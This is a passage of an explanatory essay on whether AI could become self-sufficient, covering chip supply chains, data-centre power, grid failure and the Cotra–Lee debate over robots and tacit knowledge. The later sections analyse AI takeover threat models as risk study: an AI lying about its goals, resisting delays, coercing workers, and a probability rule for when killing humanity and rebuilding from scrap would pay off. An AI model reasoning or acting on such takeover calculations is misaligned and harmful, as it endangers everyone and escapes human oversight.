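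Luna has cameras that serve as its senses and employees who serve as its moving parts, so the usual definition of embodiment doesn't settle whether it has a body. But employees use their own judgment, which is sometimes an advantage. A robot arm under Mona's control might have put the eggs in the oven, but the baristas knew not to.

To predict what an AI system can do, it matters less what we call the arrangement than how quickly its helpers respond, how accurately they report back and whether they can refuse. People who agree about those things should expect the same results, unless they disagree about whether a system needs its own body to understand the physical world. Those who think it does should expect mistakes like the one with the eggs to persist in much more capable models, however many people report back to them. Both sides can agree that Luna's shop could not open without its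 employees.

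## Could a superintelligence maintain the machines it runs on?

Luna could keep running without the shop's employees because it runs in a data centre that other people maintain. If those people stopped working, it would eventually stop too. A superintelligence could keep running without people only if machines took over the work of everyone who now supplies, powers and repairs its computers.

### From a quartz mine to a running model

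Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Miners supply very pure quartz, which manufacturers use to make silicon wafers. Chip factories then print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines. Other factories make memory chips, circuit boards and cables. Construction workers build the data centre, electricians connect it to the grid, and technicians replace the chips, fans and pumps that fail.

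Only a few companies can do each step in making the best chips, as AI Impacts notes, and they work in different parts of the world. Much of what they know exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

Even with people at every step, this supply chain can't keep up with demand. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects the shortage of fast memory for AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and some power equipment depends on materials from a handful of producers, notably in China.

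The finished machines are also hard to run. By 2027 one rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. The load on an AI data centre can swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so operators increasingly install batteries to smooth it.

### A gigawatt and twenty watts

The largest AI data centre in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts of electrical capacity for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2, which had been the largest in September, came second with 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The data centre figures leave out power for cooling, which might add a fifth. They are estimates based partly on satellite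 pictures of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours reported in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world total.

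A human brain runs on about 20 watts by the usual estimate, slightly more than Hofman's figure of 15. At full capacity, New Carlisle's computers would use as much power as 52 million brains. In about 12 seconds, they would use as much energy as a brain running constantly at 20 watts would use in its first 20 years.

Power measures how much energy a machine turns into heat each second, not what the machine accomplishes with it. An electric kettle uses as much power as a hundred brains. The site uses as much power as 52 million brains, but that doesn't mean it is, or should be, 52 million times as intelligent as a person.

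Operators can also divide a data centre among many customers and run many jobs at once, so the site isn't one mind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives Colossus 2 a projected capacity equal to 1.4 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. If New Carlisle ran a million copies of a model, each copy would use about as much power as 52 brains. If it ran ten million, each would use about as much as five. The copies could be equally intelligent in both cases.

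Another reason the ratio changes quickly is that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. A model that did the same work on a tenth of the power would be just as capable, but its ratio would be a tenth as large. Total energy use keeps growing anyway because people use AI more and give it harder tasks. Long agentic tasks, for example, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

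A gigawatt of computing is harder to keep running than a brain, because it needs the continuous output of a large power station, while a person can fuel a brain with simple food such as bread and beans. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### If everyone stopped work

Suppose every person stopped work at the same moment, and machines did only what they already do. Writers have estimated how long the electricity would last, usually to answer questions about zombies. In the table, the grid times come from National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) and The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, and the GPU lifetime comes from AI Impacts.

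| What stops | Roughly when | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Many coal-fired power stations | 12 to 18 hours | Nobody is in the control room |
| The wider American grid | About a day | Fossil-fuelled stations run out of fuel, and each shutdown triggers others |
| Most diesel backup generators | 1 or 2 days | Nobody refills the tanks or checks the oil |
| Nuclear power stations | Later than coal, but nobody knows how much | They refuel only about every 500 days |
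| Solar panels and batteries with automatic controls | Days, weeks or possibly years | Parts wear out |
| GPUs | 5 to 7 years | They reach the end of their working lives |

The grid fails quickly because its parts depend on one another. When one station shuts down, the voltage drops elsewhere, and automatic switches disconnect more equipment to protect it. Nuclear stations might not help for long, since a reactor normally shuts down when it loses its connection to the grid.

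A power grid can come close to collapse even with people running it. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes the winter storm of February 2021, when Texas could not generate enough power for everyone trying to heat their homes. The overloaded generators slowed down, and the frequency of the current, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4 before operators could cut off enough customers.

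These are rough estimates for ordinary American power stations, and the older ones predate much of today's wind and solar power. Gas arrives by pipe, so a gas-fired station might outlast a coal-fired one that needs somebody to move the coal. But electricity would probably still fail long before the chips do.

Once the power goes, cooling fails almost at once. Suppose a rack gives off 600 kilowatts, about as much as 30 boilers of 20 kilowatts each, and weighs two tonnes. It takes roughly 500 joules to warm a kilogram of metal by one degree, so with no cooling the rack would warm by

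600,000 / (2,000 × 500) = 0.6 degrees a second.

The chips would have to shut down within a minute or two. If the power stayed on, automatic pumps and fans could probably keep running for weeks or months, until a filter clogged or a seal leaked.

The chips themselves would fail gradually. If they last six years on average and fail at random, the share still working after *t* years is

*e*^(−*t*/6).

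About half the chips would remain after four years and a tenth after fourteen, so a site that began with a million would have about 100,000 by then. Chips kept cool and clean might last much longer, since owners often retire them only because newer ones do more work for the same electricity.

A superintelligence could respond by using software to disconnect every customer except the data centres. It would then need only a small fraction of the world's power stations. It might also have prepared a site with its own solar panels and batteries. Either way, a person or a machine would still have to repair broken cables.

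### Why Cotra prefers this milestone to "AGI"

In January 2026 Cotra proposed that forecasters predict self-sufficient AI instead of AGI. The writer Dean Ball had recently claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit, but she didn't think the question was worth arguing about. People interpret phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" so differently that two forecasters can give the same date for AGI and expect very different things.

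If AI systems tried to keep multiplying without any people, they might at first fit more copies onto the same chips by making their code more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, etch chips and build power stations. To keep growing, they would also need new sources of energy and materials. They might have to protect themselves from their own factories' pollution or from geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids.

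The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If everyone suddenly died while people still ran the power stations, AI systems capable of running every station might not have enough robots to take over. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage, because she expects chip makers and AI companies to automate their work within a couple of years of being able to. Anyone who expects regulation or habit to cause a longer delay disagrees with her about the future, and an argument over the word "AGI" might have hidden that disagreement.

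She also chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would eventually stop running too. But she warns against treating the milestone as an alarm, since AI systems might take control while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the route to full automation into three stages. At *adequacy*, machines can produce something in an industry without people, even if they do so badly. At *parity*, removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people. At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed it up, as it would in chess, where a human partner only hinders a computer.

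No major industry has reached adequacy. Tractors and combine harvesters make farmers far more productive, but they would stand idle without farmers. Self-sufficient AI roughly means adequacy in making and running AI, from chips to power stations. Cotra thinks AI *research* is already close to adequacy and might reach supremacy about three years after it gets there. The resulting systems could learn physical skills from much less data, and the main remaining task would be to build and deploy enough robots.

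### Ten years or fifty?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has followed self-driving cars for years, thinks that last step would be much harder. He and Cotra debated it in Asterisk in June 2026. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. He thinks it has less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving. His median estimate is fifty years.

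Lee's favourite example is Starship's sidewalk delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. Six years earlier, he had written that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere because they already worked. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, maintenance staff and thin profits held them back.

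Lee and Cotra disagree about robot hands in much the same way as Brooks and Binder do. Lee stresses touch, while Cotra thinks robots lack good brains more than good bodies. The household robots that spread peanut butter without force sensors somewhat support Cotra's view.

Repair gives Lee a better argument. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need mending after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. If a motor in a robot's elbow grinds down every week, no factory will want the robot. But robots that could repair one another might still sustain an AI population even if nobody would buy them. If each robot works *T* days between breakdowns and mending it takes *r* days of another robot's work, the share of all their work that goes on repairs is

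*r* / *T*.

If each robot broke down every seven days and each repair took one day's work, robots would spend about 14% of their time repairing each other. If each repair took seven days, they would have no time for anything else. The formula leaves out the work of making spare parts, which could easily be more than the work of repair.

They also disagree about scale. Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra asked whether he would accept a steady trend once one began, with production doubling every year. If output doubled every year from about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, factories would have made about 33 million in total by the end of 2035. Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people, so that total would be compatible with her forecast if the robots lasted and could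 do what those people do. Lee accepts that manufacturing follows fairly predictable trends once it gets going, but doubts that anyone can predict when robots will become reliable enough for such a trend to start.

### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of most physical jobs with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. A robot arm bolted to the factory floor is cheaper than a humanoid, but somebody has to bring the arm its next box of parts. Somebody also has to unload a self-driving lorry.

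The remaining work can take a lot of people because it happens in many places. Lee points out that if AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery jams. Keeping one person on site at all hours takes four people working 42 hours a week. Ten thousand mines, power stations and depots would therefore need 40,000 people, even if each person had only a few minutes of work a day.

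Cotra suggested that a few thousand people alongside millions of robots might be enough, but Lee disagreed. He expected an intermediate stage, perhaps a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, when an AI could run a whole society by directing human labour. He guessed that this would take tens of millions of people, and hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

Cotra thinks it matters how many people AI systems would depend on. If they depended on a million, most of those people would have to cooperate in a takeover, whereas a few hundred could be volunteers or people acting under threat.

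### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee imagines that everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the fabs working again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and seldom write down.

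Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because replacing scarce experts is profitable. She added that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

Lee wasn't sure that fully automating a fab would be profitable. If machines already do the routine work, replacing the remaining staff saves only their salaries and doesn't make the fab much faster. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, replied that companies trying to build fabs in America often complain of a shortage of trained workers. Cotra added that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make. The need for workers with tacit knowledge may therefore be one reason a fab is hard to automate and also one of the best reasons to try.

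Lee's thought experiment removes all the experts at once, so it mainly shows how badly AI would cope if people vanished today. If companies automate fabs over ten years, the AI systems can learn beside the people they replace and ask them what went wrong. This supports Cotra's view of the fabs, but is a weaker argument about the thousands of small suppliers whose work is too varied, or earns too little, to be worth automating. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill those gaps, just as language models learned to write essays, answer history questions and write code at around the same time.

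### Could tiny machines replace the factories?

Cotra doesn't think AI has to copy the whole human economy. A superintelligence might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they produced very small, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. In her January essay she imagined AI systems eventually running inside something like bacteria, which could multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and would need no quartz mines or lorries.

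Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take a new kind of technology and decades of work. He noted that engineers can build an aeroplane that outperforms any bird in some respects, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Machines made of steel and plastic may likewise be unable to repair themselves the way cells do.

Living cells show that self-copying machinery is physically possible, but they don't show how long it would take to design another kind. Someone who shares Kevin Kelly's view of experiments will expect many slow rounds of trial and error before anything works. Cotra is unwilling to give the route a very low probability, and this disagreement explains much of the gap between the two forecasts.

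### What would change their minds?

Both would watch how many humanoid robots factories make and how capable the robots become. Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easily people could repair them. Cheap, reliable humanoids would make him reconsider even if they had poor hands, because engineers could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still doing the last one per cent.

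A lack of humanoid robots would not worry Cotra so much, as long as other machines kept taking over more of the work. She would like to see a graph of how robot hands improve, and to know whether $100 million could buy an excellent one today. She would lengthen her forecast for this route if robots got no better at handling small changes in their surroundings over the next couple of years. Above all, she wants researchers to list who and what keeps AI running, from TSMC to the power stations, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting it. Her own figure of tens of millions is only a guess, so a count would be useful whoever is right.

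### Twenty-one technologies, rated by chatbots

In *The Emergence of Survivable Artificial Intelligence in the Physical World* (2023), the AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa listed 21 technical challenges an AI would have to overcome to survive, and concluded that those involving hardware could take more than 100 years without human help. But ChatGPT supplied the difficulty estimates, using knowledge that ended in September 2021, and Yamakawa called the result provisional.

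A follow-up paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024), compared five sets of ratings from versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The models rated each technology from 1, solvable within a few years at most, to 5, which might take more than a century. They rated the technologies for AI with people working alongside it, with people helping from a distance, and with no people at all, either on Earth or in space. In four of the five sets, the ratings rose as human help decreased. The models consistently rated self-replication among the hardest.

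The fifth set, one of the two from Gemini, reversed the order, so that AI alone in space would succeed soonest and AI with full human support would take longest. Yamakawa looked for reasons this might be true, such as plentiful sunlight and a lack of regulations. A simpler explanation is that the model got the scale backwards. Ratings from a chatbot that can give opposite answers to the same question are poor evidence for any date, and Yamakawa advises readers not to trust them much.

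The list itself is more useful because it includes jobs that are easy to forget, such as diagnosing faults, storing spare parts and keeping animals out of the equipment. But some items seem unnecessary for survival. According to the chatbots, it would be very hard for an AI to learn human ethics without human help, but a machine doesn't need human ethics to keep a power station running.

Yamakawa also points out that AI's dependence on human labor gives people something to bargain with. While that dependence lasts, both sides can gain from cooperating, and governments might delay self-sufficient AI to prolong it. An AI that wanted to survive might resent or resist the delay, so the policy could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

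### Would killing its suppliers be suicide?

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that in a world like today's, the AI would lose too: "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI [transformative AI]." Nobody would be left to run the grid or make new chips.

A very intelligent AI might work out how to do all this itself. But it would be risking its future on skills it had never used. Practising them first would be hard to hide, because people would probably notice an AI running a chip factory even if they didn't notice it lying about its goals. It could also try to persuade or force the necessary workers to help, but there are a great many of them in many countries. And if the AI didn't care about its own future, it would have less reason to seize the world's resources.

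One reader objected that this makes the AI's problems look harder than they are, because it leaves out what a clever system would do to solve them. Others argue that an AI doesn't need a chip factory before it acts, only good reason to expect that it could build one later. Once everyone was dead, it could take chips from data centres and homes and run them on solar panels while a few robots built more robots from scrap. It could also use simpler methods of making chips, such as electron beams, which can draw very fine circuits with machines that are much easier to build than the best lithography machines. These machines are far too slow for today's market, but an AI with no competitors could fill warehouses with them and wait.

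Solar panels can last for decades, so the AI could run without the grid. But its first few robots would also have to keep working long enough to make their own replacements, which no robot has ever done. If they failed first, the AI would still have thousands of working chips but no way to replace a broken cable.

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the alternative. Let *p* be the probability that the AI could rebuild after killing everyone now, and *q* the probability that it would survive if it waited until it was self-sufficient. An AI that cared only about lasting would attack now only if

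*p* > *q*.

If a superintelligence had a 60% chance of rebuilding after an attack (*p*) and a 90% chance of surviving the wait (*q*), it would wait. If it expected people to shut it down or build a stronger rival, *q* might fall to 40%, and attacking would look better. AI Impacts gives good reasons to think that *p* is low today, but says little about *q*.

Depending on people also wouldn't force an AI to obey them. A farmer who needs horses to pull the plough has a reason to keep them alive, but doesn't take orders from them. An AI that needed human workers would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, which is much weaker protection than most people would want.

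### A body and an industrial base

To last, a machine needs an industrial base that can replace its parts, and having a body of its own doesn't supply one. A robot on a desert island, with its chips on board and a solar panel on its back, has a body in the everyday sense, but when one of its chips fails, it stops, because it can't make another. A language model in a data centre has no such body but can run for as long as the surrounding industry keeps replacing parts.

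The human body's cells do much of its repair, and a small group of people can raise children with food, water and simple tools. Chips can't heal or reproduce, so repairing and replacing them depends on mines and chip factories.

If no people were left to maintain a superintelligence's computers, machines with moving parts would have to do it. But those machines needn't be the superintelligence's body, any more than the equipment in an automated laboratory would be.

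A self-sufficient AI might still have a body in Maturana and Varela's sense, because it would produce itself. Chips would run the programs that control the robots, and the robots would build the factories that make the chips. Anyone who thinks a real mind needs a living body would have to decide whether a worldwide network of mines, factories and power stations could count as a living body.
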